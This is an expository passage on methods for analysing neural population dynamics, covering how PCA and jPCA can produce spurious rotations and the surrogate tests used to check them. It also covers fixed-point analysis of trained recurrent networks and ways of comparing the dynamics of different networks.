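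Shinn drew attention to the problem in neuroscience with *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording explain that Shinn found oscillating components when applying PCA to smooth, brief signals shifted in time or space. They trace the effect to work on natural images, whose principal components also resemble Fourier waves. Because so many smooth data sets share these components, we can infer little from them about where a particular data set came from. Michaels and colleagues had already noted that the higher components can contain patterns that no single neuron shows.

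A random walk adds new noise to the previous state at each step. It has no delays and no bump, but PCA also produces smooth curves from it. For a long walk in many dimensions, the first component follows half a cycle of a cosine and holds about 61% of the variance, while the second follows a full cycle and holds about 15%. Plotted against each other, they form a parabola, often called a horseshoe. The forum post *The purposeful drunkard* warns that researchers can mistake such curves for structure in the activity of artificial neural networks, particularly those in which each layer adds an update to what came before.

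A horseshoe can appear even in data that isn't a time series. *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* examines measurements of gene activity in single cells. In simulated data where each item resembled only its neighbours in an ordering, the first two components were again shaped like sine waves, and plotting them against each other gave a horseshoe.

These curves can still carry information, though the timing of their features is more informative than their shape. A comment on *the purposeful drunkard* reports that when a process develops in stages, the second component tends to turn at the midpoint of development, even if that is far from the middle in clock time.

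### Tuned neurons with delays

The bump calculation leaves out any difference in what the neurons respond to. Michaels and colleagues added it by simulating 200 neurons during reaches in 13 directions. Each neuron had a randomly chosen preferred direction θₙ. For a reach in direction θ, its bump had the height

b = (1 + cos(θ − θₙ)) / 2

so it fired most for its preferred direction and not at all for the opposite one. These velocity-tuned neurons had no connections and no dynamics of their own.

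Churchland and colleagues had tested simulated velocity neurons and found only weak rotation, but their neurons all had the same delay relative to the hand. In earlier recordings of real neurons, the delays had a standard deviation of about 70 milliseconds. When Michaels and colleagues simulated neurons with a standard deviation of 72 milliseconds for the delays and 56 milliseconds for the bumps, jPCA found clear rotations, with 30% of the variance in the first two planes. Across many combinations, rotation increased rapidly once the delays varied by more than the width of the bump. They had to increase the noise more than 300-fold before all the structure disappeared.

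They then made the neurons sensitive to position, acceleration and jerk as well. With delays, the rotation score (the fit of a purely rotational matrix divided by that of an unconstrained one) rose to 0.89, above the 0.77 for the monkey recordings. The muscle comparison from 2012 still shows that complex signals do not always rotate. But the simulated velocity neurons were a weak control, because a realistic spread of delays reversed the result.

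### Sequences and travelling waves

Units with different delays peak one after another. Sorting them by peak time and plotting their activity as rows produces a diagonal band, like a wave passing through the population. Lebedev and colleagues centred their 2019 critique, *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, on the argument that rotations in a projection could simply reflect such a sequence. They built a model from Gaussian bumps shifted in time, and its rotation collapses if all the bumps peak together.

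*Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev, 2024) develops this argument. In the simplest version, each unit correlates only with its two neighbours in the sequence. With N units, the weight of unit l in the j-th principal component is then proportional to sin(jlπ/(N + 1)). As a narrow wave passes along the sequence, the projection onto each component follows these weights in order and so traces a sine wave, and plotting the first two projections against each other gives a loop.

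A second argument concerns the matrix D, whose entry Dᵢⱼ sums the derivative of unit i times the activity of unit j over time. Kuzmina and colleagues show that a travelling wave makes D almost skew-symmetric, the property that jPCA imposes on its fitted matrix. But D is skew-symmetric whenever all activity starts and ends at zero, with or without a wave in between. The derivative of xᵢxⱼ is ẋᵢxⱼ + xᵢẋⱼ, so Dᵢⱼ + Dⱼᵢ equals the change in xᵢxⱼ between the start and the end of the data, which is zero in this case.

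This affects the rotation score because the unconstrained matrix M is D multiplied by the inverse of the matrix of summed products of the activity. If the data have equal variance in every direction, M is also skew-symmetric and the score is exactly 1. The choice of time window can therefore raise the score, and it may explain part of the high score for the velocity neurons that Michaels and colleagues simulated. They analysed the simulation from the rise of the average activity until it fell back to the same level, but used a fixed 200 milliseconds for the monkey recordings.

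Kuzmina and colleagues also introduce a measure that avoids PCA, the gyration number. They take the largest pair of complex eigenvalues of D and divide their real and imaginary parts by the total size of all the eigenvalues. A large imaginary part indicates that a single rotation dominates, and a large real part indicates growth or decay. They applied the measure to 59 recordings from five data sets. The imaginary part was larger than the real part in most recordings that earlier papers had described as rotational. The real part was larger in two shuffled versions of the 2012 reaching data, a prefrontal recording, and a recording from the supplementary motor area during grasping.

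They report that every data set had a wave pattern and that the wave model fitted well. Because they fitted a separate bump to each neuron in each condition, a good fit shows only that each neuron's activity looks like a bump, not whether one consistent wave runs through the population. Sorting neurons by peak time creates a diagonal band even when the bumps are random. A better test is to sort the neurons using half the trials and check whether the band appears in the other half.

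In one set of grasping recordings from the somatosensory cortex, whether rotations appeared at all depended on whether the smoothing filter was 10 or 20 milliseconds wide.

Researchers disagree about whether jPCA is at fault. Dyer and Kording cite the 2019 critique as showing that jPCA finds rotational dynamics that do not exist. Kuzmina and colleagues argue that the rotations come from the structure of the data, not from jPCA. Both can be right because they are making different claims. In the delayed-bump example, the population state does trace a loop, but it is a mistake to infer that rotational dynamics produced it.

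A travelling wave can come from a network with rotational dynamics. For example, ten linear units can be connected in a ring so that each copies the previous unit's value at every step. A bump placed on one unit then travels around the ring and returns after ten steps. The weight matrix has ten eigenvalues, all of magnitude 1 and spaced 36 degrees apart, so the dynamics include rotations. But ten unconnected units could produce identical activity for one lap if they received the same input at different delays.

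*A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* (Zhang, Liu and Chen, 2021) describes a network trained to judge either the colour or the motion of dots. A cue indicated which feature to judge, and the dots appeared after a delay. During the delay, the network's units became active in sequence, and jPCA showed strong rotation. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the rotation was essentially a "by-product" of the sequence.

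But the sequence probably depended on the recurrent weights. When Zhang and colleagues ordered the units by peak time, connections from earlier to later units were stronger than those in the opposite direction. Untrained networks had neither this asymmetry nor a clear sequence. The rotation could therefore be a by-product of the sequence and still come from recurrent connections. Zhang and colleagues did not report a surrogate test of the rotation or remove the asymmetry to see whether the sequence disappeared. They did scale all the recurrent weights up or down, which tests how robust task performance is but leaves the relative strengths of the connections unchanged.

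### A permutation test that keeps the delays

Surrogate data make it possible to ask whether a rotation exceeds what simpler features predict. The choice of features to keep determines what the test can detect. Churchland and colleagues had used shuffled data in 2012 to check that rotations did not arise merely from searching a large space. Michaels and colleagues found that those controls could not separate a dynamical system from tuned neurons with delays, so they designed a covariance-matched permutation test:

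1. For each neuron separately, randomly reassign its time courses to conditions. The response to a leftward reach might become its response to an upward one.
2. Pick a neuron at random and swap two of its conditions. Keep the swap only if it brings the covariance between neurons closer to that of the original data.
3. Repeat, usually many thousands of times, until the covariance matches to within 95% on their similarity measure.
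4. Run jPCA on the result and calculate the rotation score.
5. Make up to 1,000 such surrogates. The p-value is the fraction whose score exceeds that of the original data.

The test breaks the link between neurons within a condition but preserves every firing rate, as well as each neuron's average rate and delay. If each reach sets the phase of a shared oscillation, and the rotation depends on that phase, the test should destroy the rotation. If the rotation comes from delays, it should survive, because each neuron keeps its delay.

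Michaels and colleagues tried the test on two simulations with known answers: the velocity model with delays, and a mixture of the two shared oscillations from Churchland and Cunningham's model. They then applied it to monkey recordings and to their trained recurrent network. The effect size is the difference between the real score and the average surrogate score, in standard deviations of the surrogate scores.

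| Data | Rotation score | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity neurons with delays | 0.79 | 0.71 | not given |
| Shared oscillations | 0.97 | below 0.001 | 3.2 |
| Monkey motor cortex | 0.77 | below 0.001 | 4.1 |
| Trained recurrent network | 0.74 | below 0.001 | 3.7 |

The velocity neurons failed the test despite their high score. Without the matching step, permutation destroyed the rotation even in the velocity model, so an ordinary shuffle would have made the delay artefact look significant. The matching did not simply restore the original order, since surrogates closer to that order did not score higher.

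These results are good evidence that delays and velocity tuning alone do not explain the monkey data, but weaker evidence against richer tuning models. The model with position, acceleration and jerk gave a p-value of 0.09, not far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Some versions of the velocity model gave p-values slightly below 0.05, but none did when Michaels and colleagues required 99% similarity.

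A real dynamical system can also fail the test if every condition starts the oscillation at the same phase, because reassigning conditions then changes little and the surrogates rotate too. The test needs enough data as well. In random subsets of the monkey recordings, significance generally required more than 30 neurons and more than eight conditions, but many reaching experiments use exactly eight directions.

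Kuzmina and colleagues object that shuffling adds variation within each condition and spreads the data over more dimensions, which weakens any rotation in the leading dimensions. This is a serious objection to simple shuffles. It applies less to the matched permutations because they largely restore the covariance between neurons, which determines how PCA divides the variance among dimensions.

### Tensor maximum entropy surrogates

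In *Structure in neural population recordings* (2017), Elsayed and Cunningham generated new data instead of rearranging the original. The new data share chosen averages and covariances with the original and are otherwise as random as possible. The data are arranged as a "tensor", a three-sided block of time points, neurons and conditions.

The procedure first removes the averages and calculates a covariance matrix for each side of the block (time, neurons and conditions), pooling over the other two. The time matrix describes how similar the activity is at different moments, including how smoothly it changes. The neuron matrix describes which neurons vary together, and the condition matrix describes which reaches produce similar activity.

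The next step is to find the probability distribution with the greatest entropy, meaning the greatest randomness, among those that match the averages and covariances. Its solution is a Gaussian distribution. Its independent patterns are products of one eigenvector from each covariance matrix: a time course, a set of neuron weights and a set of condition weights. If a, b and c label these three eigenvectors, the variance of the pattern is

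v(a, b, c) = 1 / (αₐ + βᵦ + γ꜀)

A numerical search chooses the values of α, β and γ so that summing v over any two labels gives the correct eigenvalue for the third. To make one surrogate, the program multiplies each pattern by an independent random number scaled by the square root of v, sums the patterns and adds back the averages. The researcher then applies the same preprocessing and jPCA to the surrogate as to the real data, and repeats the process with many surrogates to get a distribution of scores.

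The match holds on average over surrogates, so any single surrogate deviates somewhat. Because the distribution is Gaussian, the surrogates also lose features such as sudden bursts, and their firing rates can be negative. Their activity is still smooth and correlated, and some rotate by chance. If the real data score higher than nearly all of them, smoothness and the pooled correlations probably don't explain the result on their own. Kuzmina and colleagues report that this kind of test confirmed that dynamical structure in the recordings was not a by-product of simpler features.

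But passing does not rule out delays. In the surrogate distribution, the covariance between neuron 1 now and neuron 2 later equals the covariance between neuron 2 now and neuron 1 later. On average, neither neuron leads. Delayed copies of a bump have a consistent order that these surrogates lack, so they could pass the test without any recurrent mechanism. The permutation test keeps that order:

| Feature | Matched permutation | Tensor maximum entropy |
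|---|---|---|
| Smoothness over time | kept | kept on average |
| Covariance between neurons | kept to 95% | kept on average |
| Similarity between conditions | broken | kept on average |
| Order in which neurons peak | kept | broken |

If a data set passes both tests, neither the pooled covariances nor the neurons' individual delays readily explain its rotation. But a fixed sequence whose timing changes with the condition could also pass both.

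### Controls for each claim

To show that activity traces loops, a study should plot each condition separately, before and after subtracting the average across conditions, and report the angle through which the activity turns. It should show single trials as well as averages where noise permits. The loops should remain under reasonable changes to the smoothing filter and time window. Kuzmina and colleagues also recommend measuring curvature in the full state space, because they found that projecting onto principal components often distorted it and sometimes reversed the apparent direction of turning.

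To show that the loops reflect more than simple statistics, a study needs surrogate data that preserve the features behind the most plausible simpler explanation. If the units peak in sequence, the surrogates should keep each unit's delay. Alternatively, the study can estimate the delays and tuning from some conditions, use them to simulate the remaining conditions, and compare the rotation in the simulated and real data. The surrogates need the same preprocessing as the real data, and the study should report the effect size as well as the p-value.

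Neither kind of evidence establishes that a recurrent mechanism generates the loops. Kuzmina and colleagues cite a study in which networks developed rotational dynamics whether or not they had recurrent connections. In a trained network, one can test for a recurrent mechanism directly by holding the input constant, displacing the hidden state and checking whether the recurrent weights carry it around the loop. One can also remove the recurrent connections and replay the same inputs. If the units are only delayed copies of an input, changing one unit does not affect the others, and the loop remains without the connections. In the ring of ten units, a change to one unit reaches the next a step later, and cutting the connections stops the wave.

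## Dissecting a trained network through its fixed points

Because researchers know the update rule F of a trained network, they can search state space directly for its fixed points, including those where the state never settles by itself. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2013) introduced a procedure for this search that many later studies adopted. They hypothesized that a network's fixed points, together with the nearly linear dynamics around them, reveal much of how it performs its task.

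### Searching for states that do not move

Running a network until it settles finds its stable fixed points, and running the rule backwards finds points that repel in every direction. Neither method finds saddles, because a saddle repels along some directions whichever way time runs. Sussillo and Barak therefore minimised the speed of the state. For a network that updates in steps and receives a constant input, the quantity to minimise is

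q(h) = ½ |F(h) − h|²

which is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. Sussillo and Barak used continuous time, but the procedure carries over:

1. Run the trained network on its task and pick several hundred of the hidden states it passes through.
2. Starting from each of these states, adjust h to make q smaller until it stops falling. The weights don't change.
3. Call the end point a fixed point if q is zero to within numerical precision, and a slow point if q is small but not zero.
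4. Compute the Jacobian at each point and count the eigenvalues with magnitude above 1. Each one is an unstable direction.
5. Use PCA to draw the points together with some trajectories.

PCA comes last and is used only for plotting. Two fixed points that overlap in the plot are still separate entries in the list, each with its own eigenvalues.

For example, a network with a single unit and the rule h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)) has three fixed points, at 0 and at about ±0.96. Its Jacobian is the slope of the rule, 2(1 − tanh²(2h)). At 0 the slope is 2, so the point is unstable and a small displacement roughly doubles at each step. At ±0.96 the slope is about 0.17, so the points are stable and a small displacement shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. A unit that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, and never returns to 0. But gradient descent on q leads to 0 from any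 start between −0.44 and 0.44.

This unit can store one bit as the sign of h. An input x changes the rule to tanh(2h + x). If the unit is at −0.96, a pulse of 1 moves it to −0.72, and then it falls back to −0.96. A pulse of 2 moves it to 0.08, just past the unstable point at 0, and then it climbs to 0.96 without further input.

Slow points can matter as much as fixed points. With a constant input of −0.55, the unit no longer has fixed points at or above zero. A search that starts at 0.8 stops at 0.72, where the state moves by only 0.009 per step. If the unit starts at 0.96, it takes 17 steps to drift from 0.81 to 0.60, then only eight more to fall to −0.97. Sussillo and Barak call such a slow point a "ghost" of a fixed point. They note that few tasks require unlimited memory, so a slow point may be good enough for the network.

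### A three-bit memory and a sine-wave generator

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units on the three-bit flip-flop task, with one input line per bit. A search from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable and served as memories, one for each combination of the three bits. Two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. The other 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, along which the state moved to one or the other of the memories on either side.

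Three independent copies of the one-unit memory would have 3³ = 27 fixed points: 8 stable, 12 with one unstable direction, 6 with two and 1 with three. None could have four unstable directions, so the trained network is not simply three independent bits. The cube formed by the eight memories also has only 12 edges, and Sussillo and Barak note that two memories can have more than one saddle between them.

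To check that the network uses the saddles, they varied the size of one input pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to a saddle before falling back, until a large enough pulse carried it across to the new memory. This is stronger evidence than the saddle's position in a plot, although they show it for only one transition.

A sine wave is a harder test because the state keeps moving and stays far from any fixed point. They trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per second, with a constant input selecting the frequency. With the input on, the search found a fixed point in the middle of each loop that the state traced. Each fixed point had 198 stable dimensions and two unstable ones, which formed a plane where the state spirals outward. The rotation rate given by the eigenvalues closely matched the target frequency in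 all 51 cases.

However, the eigenvalues do not explain the size of the loop. In a linear system, an outward spiral would grow forever, so the network's nonlinearity must stop the growth.

Sussillo and Barak also trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two input pulses, which requires it to remember two numbers. The search found a sheet of slow points, only two of which were true fixed points. Everywhere else on the sheet the state drifted, but so slowly that they had to simulate 1,000 seconds to map the drift, while a typical trial took about 30 seconds.

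They also used this network to test the linear description. They replaced the network with a series of linear systems, always using the one for the slow point nearest to the current state. After a new pulse, the network has to store the new value and move the old one into second place. The linear systems reproduced the storing with a mean squared error of 0.0067 and the moving with one of 0.074. The values lie between −1 and 1, and the typical errors were about 0.08 and 0.27, so the linear description was much more accurate for storing the new value than for moving the old one.

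### How sentiment classifiers keep a tally

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied the procedure to a practical language task in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained four kinds of network (LSTM, GRU, a simpler gated network called the update gate RNN, and an ungated "vanilla" network) to read a text word by word and then classify it as favourable or unfavourable. They used three datasets, which held 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

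The main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp. Two or three principal components captured about 90% of the variance in its hidden states, far more than in an untrained network. When the LSTM was restarted without input from random states it had visited, its hidden state almost stopped changing within a few steps. The search found about 500 approximate fixed points for each architecture. In the LSTM, these lay along a curve whose main direction matched the output weights, so the position along the curve set the prediction.

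The eigenvalues indicate how long a word's effect on the network lasts. An eigenvalue λ corresponds to a time constant of 1/|ln|λ|| words. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words (an eigenvalue of about 0.999), and the next two had time constants of about 100. An average Yelp review is about 175 words long, so by the end the slowest mode retains about 84% of the first word's effect, while a mode with a time constant of 100 retains about 17%.

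How far a word moves the state along the line depends on two eigenvectors of the slow mode. The right eigenvector r is the direction in which a displacement persists, and the left eigenvector ℓ determines how much of an input enters the mode. If the matrix B converts a word x into an immediate push Bx on the hidden state, the word's lasting effect is r multiplied by the number ℓᵀBx.

These vectors can point in different directions. Take the Jacobian

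J = [1, 0.5; 0, 0.5]

which has an eigenvalue of 1 with r = (1, 0) and ℓ = (1, 1). A push of (0, 1) is at right angles to the line, but it becomes (0.5, 0.5), then (0.75, 0.25), and ends up as a full step along the line at (1, 0). A push of (1, −1) starts out partly along the line, but it becomes (0.5, −0.5), then (0.25, −0.25), and disappears. Anyone who judged the two words by their immediate effect in a plot would get both wrong.

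In the trained networks, favourable words such as "great" gave ℓᵀBx one sign, unfavourable words such as "horrible" gave it the other, and neutral words gave values near zero. The right eigenvector pointed along the line of fixed points. The network therefore mostly counted favourable and unfavourable words, as a "bag of words" classifier does when it ignores word order. The accuracies fit this account:

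| Test accuracy | Bag of words | Vanilla | Update gate | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4% | 93.0% | 95.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| IMDB | 88.5% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Stanford | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 80.3% | 80.1% |

The researchers suspected that the gated networks also had some mechanism for phrases such as "not bad", because the networks outperformed the bag-of-words model by a few percentage points. But the advantage is about two points on Yelp, at most half a point on the Stanford sentences, and absent on IMDB, so only the Yelp results give this idea much support.

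The linear approximation predicted the next hidden state with an error of about 10%. When the researchers ran it for many steps without correcting it, the errors accumulated, the trajectories diverged, and it classified much less accurately than the LSTM. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM. The task therefore needs little nonlinearity, and most of the drop in accuracy came from approximating a nonlinear network with a linear one.

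The line attractor appeared across architectures and data sets, except in the vanilla network trained on Yelp reviews, which had an unstable oscillation. That network was also the only one that did worse than the bag-of-words model on those reviews.

In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) studied word order with a toy task in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" negated words for four steps. A GRU trained on this task again had a line of slow points with one eigenvalue close to 1. They attributed the effects of "extremely" and "not" to other modes that decay, so the modifier's effect fades while the tally remains.

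Tasks with more possible answers need more than a single line. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), networks that sort text into N categories keep their evidence on an (N − 1)-dimensional simplex, which is a line for two categories, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment* reports that networks that answer questions about causes and effects had a separate line for each question, and that lines for questions about the same cause lay close together.

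### Where the procedure falls short

The search produces a list of points but no rule for choosing which one to use for a given hidden state. Researchers usually take the nearest, although a saddle slightly farther away may have more influence on where the state goes next. The choice affects the prediction at every step, and the errors accumulate, as they did in the sentiment networks.

A changing input causes another problem, because each input value has its own fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied networks that read text, which never provides a constant input. They searched with the input set to zero, and using the average word input, which was very close to zero, did not change their results. When a cue changes the computation, researchers have to repeat the search for each cue. If the input changes faster than the network can settle, the network's state may never come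 close to the fixed points.

The search can also miss points. It starts from states the network visited during the task, and q can have many local minima, so finding 26 fixed points does not prove that there are only 26. More starting states help but don't guarantee a complete list. States count as slow when q is below a chosen threshold, so a looser threshold gives more of them.

The mathematical justification for linearizing is weakest for some of the structures researchers care about most. The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that a nonlinear system behaves like its linear approximation near a fixed point, provided no eigenvalue has magnitude exactly 1. A perfect line attractor violates that condition at every point. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, acknowledge this gap but say it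 has not caused major problems in practice. Even where the theorem applies, it covers only a neighbourhood of the fixed point, so the eigenvalues there do not establish stability farther away.

### Training the linear description with the network

Smith and colleagues dealt with the choice of point and the accumulating error by making the linear description part of training. They trained a recurrent network F together with a second network E, a feedforward one with two layers, which takes the current state and outputs a point e to linearise around. A separate linear system with its own state a then follows the rule

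a(t) = e + J(a(t−1) − e) + B(x(t) − x*), with e = E(a(t−1))

where J and B are the derivatives of F at e with respect to the state and the input, and x* is a reference input. Because e depends on the current state, the system switches between linear rules as it moves. Training rewards correct outputs from both F and the linear system. It also penalises the distance between e and F(e), which pushes e towards a fixed point, and the distance between a and the hidden state of F, which keeps the two systems together.

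They compared the switching system with the standard procedure on a three-bit memory task and on a task where a cue says which of two noisy signals to add up. They had to restart the standard procedure's linear prediction from the true hidden state at every step. The switching system ran through whole 25-step trials without restarts and still had a much smaller average error on both tasks.

In the two-signal task, the network had a separate line of fixed points for each cue. The left eigenvector overlapped strongly with the signal the network had to accumulate and was nearly perpendicular to the other. The network could therefore receive both signals but accumulate only one. An ordinary network trained on the same task learned essentially the same solution.

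In the three-bit memory task, however, joint training changed the stability of the fixed points. An ordinary GRU had stable points at the corners of the cube and saddles between them. After joint training, the eight corner points were only marginally stable, typically with two or three eigenvalues very close to 1, and the saddles had also become marginally stable points. This happened even when Smith and colleagues started from the weights of the ordinary GRU. Joint training can therefore produce a network that is easier to describe but solves the task differently, so it doesn't always show how an existing network works.

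They also applied the method to recordings from 202 neurons during 2,296 single reaches by a monkey. They inserted the switching system into LFADS, a model that infers firing rates on single trials by training a recurrent network to generate them. The switching system could have used a different linear rule at every moment, but it used the same one for all times and all 108 kinds of reach. When they ran jPCA on the recurrent network's states, four of the linear rule's five leading planes were similar to the first four jPCA planes, and the rotation frequencies closely agreed.

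This agreement suggests that jPCA found real rotational dynamics in the fitted network. It is weaker evidence about the monkey, because both analyses describe the same model of the recordings, and a model could learn to generate rotations that, in the monkey, come from delayed inputs. The measure of similarity is also lenient. Smith and colleagues report the smallest angle between two planes and treat 30 to 40 degrees as high overlap. Random planes in 100 dimensions would be much closer to perpendicular, but the smallest angle can be small even when the planes share only one direction.

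### Curved models with one or two dimensions

Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, object to piecing together linear approximations. A linear system cannot contain two separate stable points or a limit cycle, so it cannot show how a network moves between them. They also think slow points depend too much on the chosen threshold.

Their method still starts at a fixed point and its slowest or unstable eigenvectors, but it replaces the flat space these vectors span with a curved surface tangent to that space at the fixed point. A state that starts on the surface stays on it, and nearby states approach it exponentially fast. The method uses simulated trajectories to fit the shape of the surface and a polynomial rule for movement along it, producing a nonlinear model with one or two variables.

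For a sine-wave generator with 100 units, the surface was two-dimensional and contained a limit cycle that attracted all nearby trajectories. The limit cycle explains why the spiral stops growing, which the eigenvalues in Sussillo and Barak's analysis could not. With the input for 1.9 cycles per second, the network oscillated at 1.91 and the reduced model at 1.92. However, the reduced model's trajectory error was much larger, about 0.5 on a normalised scale, perhaps because a small difference in frequency gradually puts two oscillations out of step.

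A model with one variable was enough to describe a network of 100 units, with a normalised error of about 0.03. The network reports whether a signal is positive or negative, and a cue tells it which of two signals counts. With the signal on, the model has two stable points, one for each answer, and an unstable point between them. The signal moves the unstable point along the curve, so the state starts on the correct side of it and then moves to the correct answer. For one weak signal, the direct push of the input pointed towards the wrong answer, but the network still chose correctly, so looking only at how the input pushes the state would have given the wrong explanation of this network.

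Marraffa and colleagues also reinterpret the line of slow points that earlier work had found in this network as a curve along which the state slowly approaches a stable fixed point when the signal is off. In a network of 256 units that remembers an angle, they found that the "ring attractor" has one stable and one unstable fixed point. Two curved paths from the unstable point to the stable one form the ring, so a remembered angle slowly drifts towards a single value. They argue that a ring made entirely of fixed points is unlikely because a tiny change in the weights would destroy it, whereas the ring they found would survive.

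Sussillo and Barak had already found only two true fixed points in their sheet of slow points, with slow drift elsewhere. When they added random noise to that network's recurrent weights, the sheet stayed in roughly the same place but the drift became faster. Both accounts predict the same behaviour over a normal trial, but they differ for long delays, where the reduced model predicts which memories will fade and what they will turn into. The method needs at least one approximately known fixed point, and Marraffa and colleagues have demonstrated it on only three networks with simple tasks.

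### Networks built from linear pieces

A further option is to train a network whose fixed points have exact formulas. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, use "almost-linear" networks, in which only a few units are nonlinear. Those units apply the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The pattern of units above and below zero divides state space into regions, and within each region the rule is exactly

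h(t+1) = M h(t) + b

with a different matrix M for each region. Setting h(t+1) equal to h(t) gives the candidate fixed point h* = (I − M)⁻¹ b, where I is the identity matrix. The candidate counts only if it lies in its own region.

For example, the one-unit rule h(t+1) = 0.5h + max(0, h) − 0.5 has slope 0.5 below zero and 1.5 above. Solving for a fixed point on the lower piece gives h* = −1, which is stable, and on the upper piece gives h* = 1, which is unstable. Both are fixed points of the network because each lies in the region where its piece applies. If the constant is +0.5 instead, the lower piece gives 1 and the upper piece gives −1. Both candidates lie in the wrong region, so the network has no fixed point. This check replaces the numerical search, and every state belongs to a definite linear rule.

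The formula also sets a minimum size for the network. Each region holds at most one isolated fixed point, so a network with Q isolated fixed points needs at least Q regions. P ReLU units can produce at most 2ᴾ regions, so P must be at least log₂ Q. The three fixed points of the one-bit memory therefore require at least three regions and two ReLU units.

Networks close to this limit are hard to train directly, so Tamura and Tanaka first train a larger network with ten ReLU units and list the regions it visits. They then consider making some of the ReLU units linear, which merges neighbouring regions, and reject any choice that would merge two regions with different fixed points. Finally, they gradually make the selected units linear while retraining the smaller network to follow the larger one.

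They tested the method on 2-bit and 3-bit memories and on four chaotic systems: the Dadras system and three versions of the Chua system. They started from 30 random initialisations for each task. The table shows how often each approach produced a network that performed the task with the minimal structure.

| Task | Direct training | Reduction and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 2-bit memory | 48% | 92% |
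| 3-bit memory | 29% | 78% |
| Chua, 5 fixed points | 23% | 82% |
| Chua, 7 fixed points | 3% | 49% |
| Chua, 9 fixed points | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras, 5 fixed points | 0% | 15% |

Reduction helped on every task but still failed most of the time on the last two. The larger Dadras networks had already missed some of the correct fixed points, and reduction preserves the larger network's structure. After retraining, the Dadras models had only about 22% of the true fixed points in the right places.

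The successful memory networks recovered all the stable points but only 55% of the expected saddles for two bits and 41% for three. Tamura and Tanaka expected the saddles to lie on the grid that independent bits would produce. Sussillo and Barak's three-bit network also lacked that arrangement, so a missing saddle is not necessarily an error.

The number of possible reductions grows quickly with the number of ReLU units. Listing them took a median of 0.2 seconds for ten units and 10.2 seconds for fourteen, so an exhaustive search would be impractical for networks with hundreds of nonlinear units. The exact formulas also do not apply to networks built from tanh units or gates. To use them, a researcher has to train a piecewise-linear network on the same task, and its solution may differ from the original network's.

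## Whether networks trained on one task share their dynamics

The fixed points of a single network might reflect its task or the random weights it started from. Researchers can find out which by training many networks on the same task and comparing them.

### Thousands of networks on three tasks

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. Two were the three-bit memory and the sine-wave generator that Sussillo and Barak had analyzed. The third was context-dependent integration, the two-signal task from the previous section, in which a cue selects the signal to add up. They combined four architectures (vanilla, update gate, GRU and LSTM) with two activation functions (tanh and ReLU), three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units) and four strengths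 of a penalty on large weights. They trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starts.

They first compared trajectory shapes with SVCCA, which is canonical correlation analysis applied to the principal components that explain about 95% of the variance. They defined the distance between two networks as one minus the average correlation. In all three tasks, the networks clustered by architecture and by activation function, so an LSTM and a vanilla network that did the same task equally well had differently shaped trajectories.

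The problem with this measure is that networks that receive the same inputs can have similar activity even if some of them can't do the task. In one example, a trained tanh network correlated more strongly with each of two untrained networks, one tanh and one ReLU, than with a trained ReLU network.

The researchers then compared fixed points. In the memory networks, they placed the state slightly off each fixed point 100 times and recorded which fixed point it went to next. The resulting table of transition probabilities doesn't depend on whether the cube of memories is stretched or skewed. The tables were very similar across architectures. In the sine-wave task, every architecture had the arrangement that Sussillo and Barak had found, with one spiralling fixed point per frequency. In the integration task, all the architectures had an approximate line attractor.

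Some dynamical properties did vary. Vanilla networks held the running total in a single mode with an eigenvalue of 1, while gated networks spread it over several modes with eigenvalues near 1. The arrangement of fixed points along the line also differed between tanh and ReLU networks.

The comparison also requires every network to have the same number of fixed points. For the memory task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore discarded the networks with an unusual number, less than 10% of the total. These networks were the most likely to have solved the task differently, so excluding them probably makes the agreement look slightly stronger than it is.

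### Dynamical similarity analysis

Matching fixed points requires the update rule, which nobody has for a brain. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond Geometry*, needs only recorded activity:

1. Join each state to several earlier ones to make a longer vector, (x(t), x(t−1), …, x(t−p)).
2. Reduce these vectors to their r leading components and rescale the components to equal variance.
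3. Use regression to find the matrix A that best predicts the next reduced vector from the current one.
4. Repeat for the second system and compute the distance between the two matrices,

d(A₁, A₂) = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

Here C ranges over all rotations and reflections, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The delayed copies help because a nonlinear rule becomes linear when it acts on a rich enough set of functions of the state. In theory this set is infinite, and the delayed copies approximate it with a finite one.

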